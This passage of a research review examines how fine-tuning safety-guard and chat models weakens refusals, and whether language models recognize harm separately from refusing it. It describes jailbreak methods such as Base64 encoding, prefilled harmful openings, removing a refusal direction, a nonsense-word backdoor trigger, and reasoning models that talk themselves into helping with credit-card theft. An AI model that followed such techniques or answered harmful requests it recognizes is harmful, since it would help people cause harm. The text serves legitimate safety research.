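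The idea is reasonable but hasn't been tested directly, because the researchers never measured how concentrated the safety directions were before training, in the guards or in any chat model. The three drift ratios are in the order it predicts, with Granite highest and Llama Guard lowest, but three models would fall into a given order by chance one time in six. Granite is also by far the smallest of the three. A proper test would compare a guard with the chat model it came from, count how many directions each needs to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and then train both on Alpaca.

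The study compares Granite's loss of 85 points with a loss of about 55 points in chat models, which it credits to Qi and colleagues' work with Alpaca. The second figure is wrong or at least misattributed. In the Alpaca experiments, harmfulness rates rose by only 26.3 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15.8 for Llama 2. A keyword count, which is closer to the method used on the guards, rose by about 33 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues do report a rise of 54.2 points for Llama 2, but that came from ten examples written to make the model obedient, so it isn't a result about benign fine-tuning. If Granite's result is real, the correct figures would make guards look even more fragile relative to chat models.

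### A penalty for moving the safety directions

To prevent the damage, Hossain and colleagues propose Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization, or FW-SSR. While the guard trains on its new task, a frozen copy of the original reads a set of harmful and harmless prompts alongside it. The loss has an extra term that grows as the two models' activations move apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_t\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{\ell}\left\lVert \hat F_\ell \odot U_\ell^{\top}\big(h_\ell(x;\theta)-h_\ell(x;\theta_0)\big)\right\rVert^2$$

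Here $h_\ell(x;\theta)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$, and $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights. $U_\ell$ keeps only the part of the change in the 32 safety directions, and $\hat F_\ell$ gives some directions more weight than others. $\lambda_t$ is the strength of the penalty, and it rises when the new task and the penalty would move the weights in opposite directions.

Both refinements have somewhat misleading names. The formula for $\hat F_\ell$ uses the average squared size of the activations, so it protects the directions in which activations are large, whereas Fisher information normally measures how sensitive a model's output is to a change. The adaptive strength varies little. It starts at 0.1 and can change by at most 2.5% every 20 steps, so the nine changes possible in 188 steps keep it between about 0.08 and 0.125.

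With the method's penalty, Granite refused 75% of the harmful prompts, with a CKA of 0.98, and WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, below where it started. If Granite's ordinary run was faulty, its recovery may only show that the second run didn't have the same fault. WildGuard's result is harder to dismiss, because it gave about 14 harmful answers with the penalty and 67 without it. But it refused only four of the 20 keyword-test prompts, fewer than the original guard's seven, so something other than refusal must account for much of the improvement. Perhaps the penalty helped it keep writing labels.

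The researchers think FW-SSR sharpened WildGuard's boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. They cite an increase in the distance between the two groups' averages, from 37.1 to 62.7, but their main table shows it shrinking from 11.03 to 8.64, and they don't explain the discrepancy. For Granite, the distance recovers to 93% of its original value in the table but to 14% in the plot.

Hossain and colleagues report no measure of how well the models learned the new task. A strong enough penalty would protect a guard by preventing it from learning anything, and so would stopping the training early. They say FW-SSR preserves usefulness in the new domain, and they mention experiments that isolate each part of the method, but they report no results for either. They also don't measure whether any of the guards still labeled prompts correctly.

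### Guards retrained on new attacks

A small number of studies examine label accuracy, mostly as part of efforts to keep guards up to date. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to update them, finding that Llama Guard 8B caught 72% of plain harmful prompts but only 12% of the same kind of prompt written in Base64, a simple text encoding.

Training a guard only on attacks could teach it to label safe prompts unsafe, the opposite of the failure to recognize harm that Hossain and colleagues warn about. Yang and colleagues may have had this problem without noticing it. They updated guards with jailbreak prompts, about 50 for each of ten kinds of attack, all of them unsafe. They then tested the guards on 954 ordinary prompts, of which 640 were unsafe. Llama Guard 3 8B finished with a median F1 of 80%, ranging from 77% to 81% depending on the attack. If F1 is calculated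 for the unsafe class, as is usual, a guard that labeled all 954 prompts unsafe would score 80.3%.

They also built a much smaller guard from GPT-2 and compared two ways of updating it. With full fine-tuning, it caught all the new attacks and scored 80.0% or 80.1% on ordinary prompts each time, almost exactly what a model that flags everything would score. With LoRA, it caught 99% of the attacks on average and scored about 85% on ordinary prompts. LoRA seems to have preserved more of the guard's ability to tell safe prompts from harmful ones, though only the false-alarm rate on the 314 safe prompts could confirm that.

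### Retraining without losing accuracy

A broader mix of examples gives better results. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) retrained the smallest Qwen3Guard to judge long conversations and records of AI agents' actions. They took 1,000 safe and unsafe cases from public safety datasets and rewrote each in several formats, including the plain prompt-and-reply format the guard was originally trained on.

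The guard's F1 rose by an average of 45 points on three tests with unfamiliar formats or policies and fell by an average of 0.35 points on eight tests of ordinary prompts and replies. The largest fall was about one point, from 76.92 to 75.91. This is the best before-and-after measurement of a finished guard, and it shows almost no forgetting. But the conditions were favorable, because the training cases came from some of the same datasets as the eight tests, and Pham and colleagues added two training objectives to the usual one. They don't report how well the guard keeps its old abilities without those objectives. They also attached a separate classification layer, so the new guard no longer has to write its verdict as text, and its scores don't measure how it would reply in chat.

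Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates its commercial guard by training the original Qwen3 1.7B model on all the examples it has kept so far, rather than fine-tuning the finished guard again. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six of these updates, each adding protection against a new threat, such as requests written in classical Chinese. Across six general benchmarks, the average F1 rose from 85.3 before the updates to 86.8 after the last one. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more, and one fell by four points in a single update before recovering.

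Ming and colleagues also show that the choice of examples matters a lot. When they added only the gambling examples that the existing guard got wrong or was unsure about, the new version wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless gambling prompts. Also including some easy examples, mostly of the kind the guard already handled well, reduced this to 1.5%.

If a guard receives its rules in the prompt, a policy change may not require new training. *BabelSafe* (2026) tested a multilingual guard of this kind, trained on some rules in an initial stage and others in a later one. Its F1 on simple requests was 0.97 for both sets of rules, and on chatbot replies it was 0.66 for the older rules and 0.67 for the newer ones. There is no score from before the second stage, so a small loss on the older rules could have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models also take a written policy, and a company that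 uses them can often edit the policy without changing the weights.

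## Whether recognizing harm and refusing it are the same ability

Training a chat model to label text gives it practice in recognizing harm but not in refusing. If a chat model refuses because it has recognized harm, a classifier that recognizes harm better should refuse at least as reliably as the model it was trained from. If the two abilities are separate, training can improve a model's recognition of harm while weakening its refusals.

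Research on the inner workings of chat models mostly suggests that recognizing harm and refusing it are separate abilities, though not completely independent ones. Recognizing that a request is harmful normally helps trigger a refusal, but a model can recognize the harm and still answer, and fine-tuning on harmless data can make this much more common. Nobody seems to have checked how training a model to label harmful content affects the link between recognition and refusal.

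### What a direction is

Much of the evidence concerns directions in a model's activations, like the one Hossain and colleagues used to separate harmful from harmless prompts in guards. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that controls refusal. They started with the same subtraction of averages, using 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones:

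$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} h(x)$$

Here $H$ is the harmful set, $B$ the harmless set, and $h(x)$ the activation for prompt $x$ at a chosen layer and position. The direction is the difference of means, harmful minus harmless, scaled to length 1. For example, if each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 4) for harmless ones, the difference would be (4, −3). Its length is 5, so the direction would be (0.8, −0.6).

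Researchers find where a new prompt falls along that direction by multiplying each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction, then adding the results. An activation of (4, 2) gives 3.2 − 1.2 = 2.0. The harmful average is 3.4 and the harmless average is −1.6, so the new prompt is closer to the harmful end. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

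Arditi and colleagues computed a difference like this at every layer, at each position in the part of the chat template that follows the user's message. They used the one with the strongest effect on refusal as the refusal direction. In all 13 chat models they studied, the largest with 72 billion weights, adding this direction to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

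A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. The researchers computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, unanswerable questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any one of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. The safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest, so a test of a guard's refusals should use a direction computed from harmful requests.

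The contrast used to find the "refusal direction" can't by itself separate refusal from harmfulness. The models Arditi and colleagues tested refused nearly all the harmful instructions and accepted nearly all the harmless ones, so the average activations for the two sets differ in both.

### The classifier inside a chat model

*Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest version of the view that recognizing harm and refusing it share a basis. It proposes that safety training embeds a safety classifier in a chat model, and that this classifier determines whether the model refuses. If so, training the model to label harm would mostly teach it to output a classification that already controls its refusals.

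To look for a safety classifier inside five chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, researchers trained a linear classifier on activations from partway through each model to predict whether the full model would refuse. The first 20% of the layers were enough to predict refusals with an F1 score above 80%. In every model, harmful and harmless prompts were also more clearly separated in the middle layers than at the end, which suggests that the model sorts them well before it starts to write.

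But a high score doesn't show that the classifier controls refusal. Llama 2 refused 518 of the 520 harmful prompts in one test set and 72 of the 520 harmless ones. A detector that flagged exactly the harmful prompts and contained no information about refusal would predict Llama 2's refusals with an F1 of 0.93. For the other four models, it would score between 0.94 and 0.97. On a harder test set, the range would be 0.83 to 0.95. The experiment is good evidence that chat models recognize harm early, but it leaves open whether refusal depends on anything else. The 72 harmless prompts that Llama 2 refused would be more informative, but an overall F1 score doesn't show how well the classifier handled them.

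In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the connection between harm recognition and refusal by intervening in it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they found the features that most affected refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They treated features common to all seven categories as refusal features, and those specific to some categories, such as violence or drugs, as harm features.

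Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random feature sets 100 times larger weakened them by only 5% and 19%. Recognizing harm therefore seems to be an earlier step that helps produce refusal. Label training could then strengthen refusals, but only if the later step stays intact.

The connection was weaker in Llama, where suppressing the harm features alone did little to stop the model from refusing. Successful jailbreaks reduced Llama's refusal features by 40% and its harm features by only 10%. Both results depend on how Yeo and colleagues sorted the features. A feature that represents harm in general would appear in all seven categories, and they would have counted it as a refusal feature.

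### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, removed the ambiguity in the original contrast by including a chat model's mistakes. They divided harmful and harmless requests by whether the model refused or accepted them, then compared the four groups. An accepted harmful request should produce activations similar to those for other harmful requests if the activations represent harm, or to those for other accepted requests if they represent refusal.

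The activations grouped the prompts by harmfulness at the last token of the user's message, whether or not the model refused, and by refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers. The same request can therefore fall among the harmful prompts at the first position and among the prompts the model accepted a few tokens later.

The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1, according to slides by Zhao and colleagues. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to show that the directions have different roles.

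Researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a request to make a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the slides show the refusal direction changing a correct "Certainly" to "No".

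This is a judging task much like a guard's, and it suggests that a refusal signal can interfere with a verdict. In Granite Guardian, for example, "No" means the text is harmless, so a strong refusal signal could in principle push the guard toward labeling harmful text as harmless.

In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader reasonably objected to calling this direction "refusal", because answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the direction may simply make a model produce words that express refusal. The experiment still shows that the direction doesn't represent harm, since adding a harm signal should have pushed the answer toward "Certainly".

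Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness signal as a detector, called Latent Guard. It correctly classified 75% of persuasive jailbreaks that had worked against Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 8B correctly classified 17.8%. This was one of Latent Guard's best results, but it shows that an ordinary chat model can contain a usable harm signal even when it complies. A guard developer may be training a model to output something its activations already represent.

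Some of that signal seems to predate safety training. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* followed an open model through training. The post reports that harmfulness directions from late in pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions or refuse, had a modest effect when added to the finished chat model. Directions from after pretraining worked much better.

### Close in the middle, separate at the end

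The two views may partly describe different layers. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions throughout Llama 3.1 8B and found that they were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. It found the same overall pattern in five model families. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues could therefore find one shared classifier in a model's earlier layers even though its harm and refusal signals separate later.

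*HARC* also shows that position alone doesn't explain the difference Zhao and colleagues found between the harmfulness and refusal directions, which they had computed at different positions. Chua and colleagues recomputed both directions from the model's reply. In the late layers, each direction stayed close to its counterpart from the prompt, while harmfulness and refusal remained nearly at right angles to each other.

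Other recent work also suggests that recognizing harm and refusing it are separate abilities. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model detected harm similarly across languages in its middle layers, but produced refusals in later layers and refused unevenly across languages. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that post-training concentrates refusal production in late layers. A guard learns a new kind of output, so it would be useful to know whether label training mostly changes those same layers.

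Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate both directions together on harmful requests. The average attack success rate fell by a factor of almost five in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Part of the training directly rewarded written refusals, so the improvement can't all come from coupling the two directions. But ordinary safety training had evidently left the connection between them weak, and it could be strengthened.

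### Models that judge correctly and answer anyway

The same gap is visible without looking at activations. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) gave models jailbreak prompts and asked them either to judge whether the request was harmful or to respond to it. Llama 3.1 8B recognized 100% of the harmful requests disguised by one jailbreak but resisted only 34%. With a different jailbreak, Qwen2.5 7B recognized 84% and resisted 8%.

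Asking for a judgment also changed the activations. The jailbreaks had moved harmful requests toward the region occupied by harmless ones, and the instruction to judge moved them back. The model may therefore recognize some harm only when the prompt asks for a judgment, as a guard's template does. If so, a guard's accuracy with that template is weak evidence of what it will recognize in ordinary chat.

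In tests by Ding and colleagues, prompting a model to judge whether a request was harmful didn't reliably lead it to refuse harmful requests. Their defense, SAGE, prompts a model to check a request for harm and refuse if it finds any. Without further training, SAGE reduced the average attack success rate from 57% to 1% for Llama and from 67% to 1% for Qwen. When they kept the instructions to check for harm but removed those on how to respond, the attack success rate on two difficult jailbreaks was 15% for Llama, 58% for Qwen and 87% for Gemma 2 9B, compared with at most 2% for the full prompt.

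The Gemma figure overstates the danger, though, because any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a successful attack. On one of the two jailbreaks, the attack success rate for Gemma was 86%, but the average harm score was 1.16 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. Many of those replies may have been analyses or verdicts, which keyword tests of guards can also mistake for compliance.

Jailbreaks are designed to defeat refusal, so they may exaggerate how weak the connection between recognizing harm and refusing it is in ordinary use. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, provide more relevant evidence because they used plain harmful requests. They tested models that various developers had trained to reason through problems in mathematics, science or code. Before that training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful prompts. Afterward, they did so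 for 60% to 95%.

The models still recognized the harm. When asked whether the same prompts were safe or unsafe, they labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. In chat, they often reasoned their way into helping. One model, asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, then helped. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. In more than 85% of these cases, the model's reasoning also included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal. Self-jailbreaking accounted for roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so something else must explain the rest.

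They examined one of these models, s1.1-7B, in more detail. Its developers had fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on only 1,000 reasoning problems. After this training, the compliance signal in its activations on harmful requests had moved from strongly negative to strongly positive, with the largest change in the later layers. As the model reasoned, sentences that made excuses for the user increased the compliance signal by 3.1 and reduced the perceived-harm signal by 2.9. When the researchers had the model rewrite those sentences without the excuses, neither signal changed much.

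After training had weakened the model's refusals, raising its perceived-harm signal brought them back. Recognizing harm still influenced whether the model refused, so the two abilities were separable but not independent. Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data also restored refusal rates to above 95%, though about 37% of the model's safe replies still contained some self-jailbreaking in their reasoning.

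Yong and Bach measured recognition only on harmful prompts, and the 100% and 84% that Ding and colleagues report also cover only harmful prompts. A model that labeled every prompt harmful would score at least as well. Zhao and colleagues avoid this weakness because their four groups include harmless prompts.

### Four combinations

The table sorts these results by whether the model showed evidence of recognizing harm and whether it refused. For Ding and colleagues' models, each percentage is the smallest possible share of requests that the model recognized as harmful but failed to resist. For example, if Llama recognized every request as harmful and resisted 34%, it must have recognized the other 66% and failed to resist them.

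| | Refuses | Doesn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognizes harm** | Ordinary chat models given plain harmful requests (Arditi and colleagues; Noirot Ferrand and colleagues) | Harmful requests that a chat model accepted (Zhao and colleagues); Llama 3.1 8B (at least 66%) and Qwen2.5 7B (at least 76%) under jailbreaks (Ding and colleagues); models trained on math, science or code (Yong and Bach) |
| **Shows little or no recognition** | Harmless requests that a chat model refused (Zhao and colleagues); the yoga question, with the refusal direction added (Arditi and colleagues) | Harmful requests hidden in computer code, while the model reads the prompt (Chua and colleagues) |

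If models refused exactly the requests they recognized as harmful, the top right and bottom left cells should be nearly empty. The top right cell has the most entries, though partly because researchers chose prompts or models they expected to fail. The bottom left cell also matters for testing guards, since a guard that refuses a harmful request in chat may be reacting to alarming words instead of recognizing harm.

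A guard that replies with a label when asked about the phone's pin code would also go in the top right cell, so the table doesn't separate it from Yong and Bach's models, which gave harmful answers.

### What each view predicts for a guard

Suppose a developer trains a chat model to label text as safe or harmful, then tests it in an ordinary chat template. If recognizing harm and refusing it rely on the same ability, a model that gets better at labeling should refuse harmful requests at least as reliably as before, and should refuse fewer harmless requests that only sound harmful. It should refuse far fewer harmful requests only if it has also become worse at recognizing harm. If the two abilities are separate, label accuracy is a poor predictor of refusals, which could fall while the labels improve.

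The gpt-oss-safeguard models fit the second prediction slightly better, since they got better at labeling but a little less safe in chat. But the shared-basis view could still be right if the models' recognition improved only when they had a policy to apply and got worse in chat.

Counting refusals can't settle that disagreement. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a fall in refusals could mean either that the model no longer represents the harm or that it no longer acts on it. In the first case the model needs more or better safety data, and in the second it needs a repair to how it uses what it recognizes. The researchers tried to tell the two apart by reading a model's activations, but they withdrew the attempt because their detector wasn't reliable enough.

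The missing experiment would measure the harm and refusal directions in the same model before and after label training. Researchers could do this with ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian or Qwen3Guard-Gen. They would send both versions the same harmful requests, harmless requests, and harmless requests that sound harmful, all in the ordinary chat template. They would measure the harm direction at the end of the user's message and the refusal direction at the end of the prompt.

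| Harm signal in chat | Refusal signal in chat | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Holds or grows | Holds or grows | Label training preserved or strengthened both, as a shared basis predicts |
| Holds or grows | Falls | The guard still recognizes harm but has become less inclined to refuse |
| Falls | Falls | Recognition now depends on the guard's template, and refusal has fallen with it |
| Falls | Holds | The guard refuses for reasons other than recognized harm |

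*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction in three chat models during fine-tuning on instruction-following data and found that it drifted in all of them, with the largest shift early in training. If guard models behave the same way, even a short period of label training could matter. The study didn't measure drift in the harmfulness direction.

Weaker activation along the original refusal direction could mean that the guard represents refusal less strongly, or that it represents refusal just as strongly in a new direction. *RefusalGuard* distinguishes these cases by measuring activations against the original directions and then estimating the directions again from the fine-tuned model. The second step could be difficult with guards, because a direction estimated from a guard's activations on harmful and harmless prompts may mostly reflect whether the guard is about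 to write "unsafe" or "safe", even when the prompts are in a chat template.

The researcher would therefore need to read the replies as well. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scored 91,090 replies to harmful prompts for refusal and for safety, and the two scores disagreed on 9,653 of them. In 92% of those cases, Llama Guard rated the reply safe although the reply contained no recognizable refusal. Even the internal refusal signal may not predict the reply. Zhao and colleagues report on their project page that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests reversed the models' behavior but had little effect on their internal signals for harmfulness or refusal.

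A further test would be to strengthen the harm signal in a finished guard and see how it responds in chat. Yong and Bach's model began refusing again when they strengthened its harm signal. If a guard also began refusing again, recognition would still be connected to refusal after label training. If it wrote "unsafe" more often instead, label training would have connected recognition to the label.

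## How training on labels could disturb refusal

Fine-tuning can leave a model able to recognize harm but less likely to refuse. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but the experiments behind them trained models on other tasks, so applying them to guard models is an inference. Most of the explanations give some reason to expect guard training to weaken refusal. The best reason to expect only a small loss is that much of what a model learns depends on the chat template used in training, and guards usually learn their labels in a template of their own.

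### Forgetting

When a model learns a new task, training may change weights that refusal also depends on. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracks this change during training. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on harmful answers and trained another to prefer safe replies. They then subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights to get a "danger direction" and a "safety direction", respectively.

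They then trained Qwen3 8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly. Its weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. The weights moved quickly at first, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score dropped below 1 later, as the movement slowed. If guard training follows the same pattern, a model's refusals could be nearly intact when a developer checks partway through, and most could still be gone by the end.

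Training on more examples did more damage, but the choice of examples also made a large difference. The researchers ranked harmless examples from Dolly by how strongly each one pushed the weights toward unsafe rather than safe behavior. Qwen3 8B gave harmful answers to 71.3% of test prompts after training on 1,000 of the riskiest examples, and to 2.6% after training on 1,000 of the least risky.

Their analysis also suggests a cheap test for guard data. For a training example $z$, the push along the danger direction is roughly

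$$(\theta' - \theta_0)\cdot(\theta_d - \theta_0) \;\approx\; \eta\,\big[L(z;\theta_0) - L(z;\theta_d)\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model's weights, $\theta'$ is the weights after one training step on $z$, $\theta_d$ is the weights of the copy trained on harmful answers, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the loss. The push is positive if the harmful copy assigns the example's output a higher probability than the original model does. A copy trained to write long harmful answers probably assigns the bare label "unsafe" a lower probability, so a typical guard example might push the weights away from $\theta_d$. Nobody seems to have checked this, though it takes only two loss measurements per example. A full risk score would also need to normalize the size of each update, because the researchers found that short outputs otherwise get inflated scores.

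*RefusalGuard* measures how refusal changes in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B over 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. It treats refusal as a small group of related directions. On harmful prompts, the alignment between the model's activations and its original refusal directions fell from 0.91 to 0.63, and attack success rose from 7% to 41%. The refusal directions themselves also shifted.

The training updates increasingly acted on those same directions. The part of an update that lay along them grew from 0.12 to 0.46 times the length of the whole update. For a random update, the figure would be only about 0.03, since the paper's statistics list four refusal directions and the model's activations have 4,096 dimensions. This supports the researchers' view that general forgetting isn't an adequate explanation and that fine-tuning interferes with refusal specifically. But it isn't clear whether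 this run used harmless data, since most of the paper's experiments used ten harmful examples.

The paper's runs on harmless data are closer to guard training. After LoRA training, Llama's attack success rates on three sets of harmful prompts were 34% to 39% for mathematics, 33% to 38% for medical exam questions and 35% to 40% for general instructions. Such similar rates suggest that the form of the training answers made little difference, so training on a guard's labels might weaken refusal too. This evidence is less convincing because refusals and successful attacks always add up to 100%, so a reply that neither refused nor helped had to count as one or the other. Some of the scores are also hard to reconcile. After the medical training, 42% of replies on one set received a top or near-top harmfulness rating, but only 35% counted as successful attacks.

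If forgetting is the main cause, a guard model should label well in its own template but refuse less often in chat, and its refusals should decline further as training moves the weights further. Training on guard data might weaken refusal more than training on arithmetic does, because harmful prompts activate the refusal directions during training, making the updates more likely to change them.

### The first words of a reply

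Refusals usually begin with one of a few phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama 2 7B Chat began its replies to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that safety training changes the first few tokens of a reply much more than the rest.

Much of their evidence comes from writing the start of a model's reply and letting the model continue. The Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. When they gave the safety-trained chat model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time.

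Harmless fine-tuning can disturb these openings too. Chat models learn to begin helpful replies with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but many training sets go straight to the answer. The model therefore gives the first few tokens of those answers low probability, which makes the early updates at those positions large. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to turn questions into database queries. Its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 13.6% in the first 10 steps, then reached only 14.9% after more than 600. Training on chat summaries showed the same pattern, with a rate of 22.1% after 10 steps and 25.5% at the end.

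The conflict is even more direct for a guard model that outputs only a label, because it learns to output "unsafe" where the chat model would have begun a refusal with "I".

Suppose a chat model reads the question about the phone's pin code and can start its reply with only three tokens. "I" begins a refusal, "Sure" begins a harmful answer, and "unsafe" is a label. The model gives each token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step on the label "unsafe" changes each token's score $z_i$ as follows:

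$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + s\,\big(\mathbb{1}[i=\text{unsafe}] - p_i\big)$$

The term in brackets is $1-p_i$ for "unsafe" and $-p_i$ for the other two tokens, where $p_i$ is the token's current probability. The step size $s$ is 2 here, much larger than in real training.

| First token | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 90% | 26% | 10% |
| "unsafe" | 6% | 68% | 86% |
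| "Sure" | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Ratio of "I" to "Sure" | 22.5 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

Training on labels lowers the probability of the most likely wrong token the most. For a harmful request, that token is the start of a refusal, such as "I". "Sure", which would start a compliant answer, ends up about as likely as before, but "I" loses most of its lead over "Sure".

The effect in ordinary chat depends on how much of this change carries over. If all of it does, the guard answers harmful requests with labels, so its attack success rate stays near 4% even though its refusal rate has collapsed. If none of it does, the guard refuses as before. Partial transfer is the dangerous case, because the guard doesn't write labels in chat but is still less likely to start its reply with "I". With "unsafe" removed from the last column, the model would start with "I" 73% of the time and "Sure" 27% of the time.

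The example shows the direction of the pressure but not its strength, because real training changes weights that affect every token and every prompt, not just three scores. The pressure may be weaker in practice because the guard's template includes a request for a label, so a capable chat model would probably start with a much higher probability for "unsafe" than 6%.

The choice of label could also matter. Granite Guardian's label for harmful text is "Yes", which is also a natural way to begin helping someone. A guard that started its chat replies with "Yes" might go on to answer the request, although guards usually learn to stop right after the label. The gpt-oss-safeguard models reason before giving a verdict, so their labels don't compete directly with the first word of a refusal. If competition for the first token is the main cause of lost refusals, those models should lose fewer than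 guards that write only a label.

Qi and colleagues tested their explanation by penalizing changes to the model's token probabilities during fine-tuning, with a much stronger penalty on the first five tokens. Their comparison runs applied a weak penalty to every token equally. These are the resulting harmfulness rates for Llama 2:

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Strong penalty on first tokens | Weak penalty on all tokens |
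|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 86.2% |
| Chat summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |

On harmful data, protecting the first tokens accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On harmless data, which is closer to what a guard is trained on, the weak penalty worked almost as well without special protection for those tokens. The penalized runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps, when ordinary training does most of its damage, and this may account for part of the improvement. The evidence that first tokens explain the damage from harmless data is therefore fairly weak. Gemma 1.1 7B, which the researchers trained at a lower learning rate, barely changed on either harmless task even without a penalty.

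Newer safety training may also make refusals less dependent on how a reply begins. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a method that presents the training examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. A guard made from such a model might keep resisting harmful requests even if label training changed how its replies begin.

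### Learning that stays in the template

Developers usually train a guard in one template, and anyone who tests its refusals in chat uses another. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show how much this difference can matter in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K and OpenOrca, a set of general instructions, using several templates. They then tested each model on 400 direct harmful requests, both in its training template and in Llama's plain chat template.

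| Training data | Training template | Attack success, training template | Attack success, plain chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.75% |
| GSM8K | Alpaca's, without chat markers | 57.5% | 4.92% |
| GSM8K | Alpaca's, inside chat markers | 46.42% | 8.08% |
| GSM8K | Chat with a safety prompt | 18.08% | 6.83% |
| GSM8K | Plain chat | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| OpenOrca | Alpaca's, inside chat markers | 44.75% | 5.0% |
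| OpenOrca | Chat with a safety prompt | 21.5% | 18.5% |
| OpenOrca | Plain chat | 36.25% | 36.25% |

The model trained on mathematics in Alpaca's template looks badly damaged when tested in that template, at 57.5%, but in plain chat it is close to where it started. This is the best evidence that a guard would keep most of its refusals, because a guard's template is also unlike ordinary chat.

But the separation isn't complete, because every fine-tuned model in the table did worse in plain chat than the original, whichever template it trained in. Changing templates can also increase harmful answers. The OpenOrca model trained with a safety prompt gave harmful answers to 21.5% of requests in its own template, but to 45.75% in Alpaca's template inside chat markers. Some templates seem to draw harmful answers more easily than others, so a test in a single chat template could miss damage that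 appears in another.

The content of a request can trigger the new behavior too. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that begin like school math problems and end by asking for a social media post encouraging something dangerous. Training on GSM8K in plain chat raised attack success from 4% to 22% on these prompts and from 2.75% to 11% on the direct requests. The equivalent for a guard would be a harmful request that looks like a moderation task, such as when a user pastes in text, asks for a verdict, and then asks for a more effective version of the text. No published test of guards seems to include prompts like this.

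A model can learn to treat the same kind of harmful request differently in two settings. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests but answer them when they were followed by three nonsense words. Attacks succeeded 90.9% of the time with the words and 7.6% without them. A guard's template could similarly signal when to write labels. But Qi and colleagues' training set included refusals for the normal setting. Guard training usually has no such examples, so nothing in it reinforces refusal in chat.

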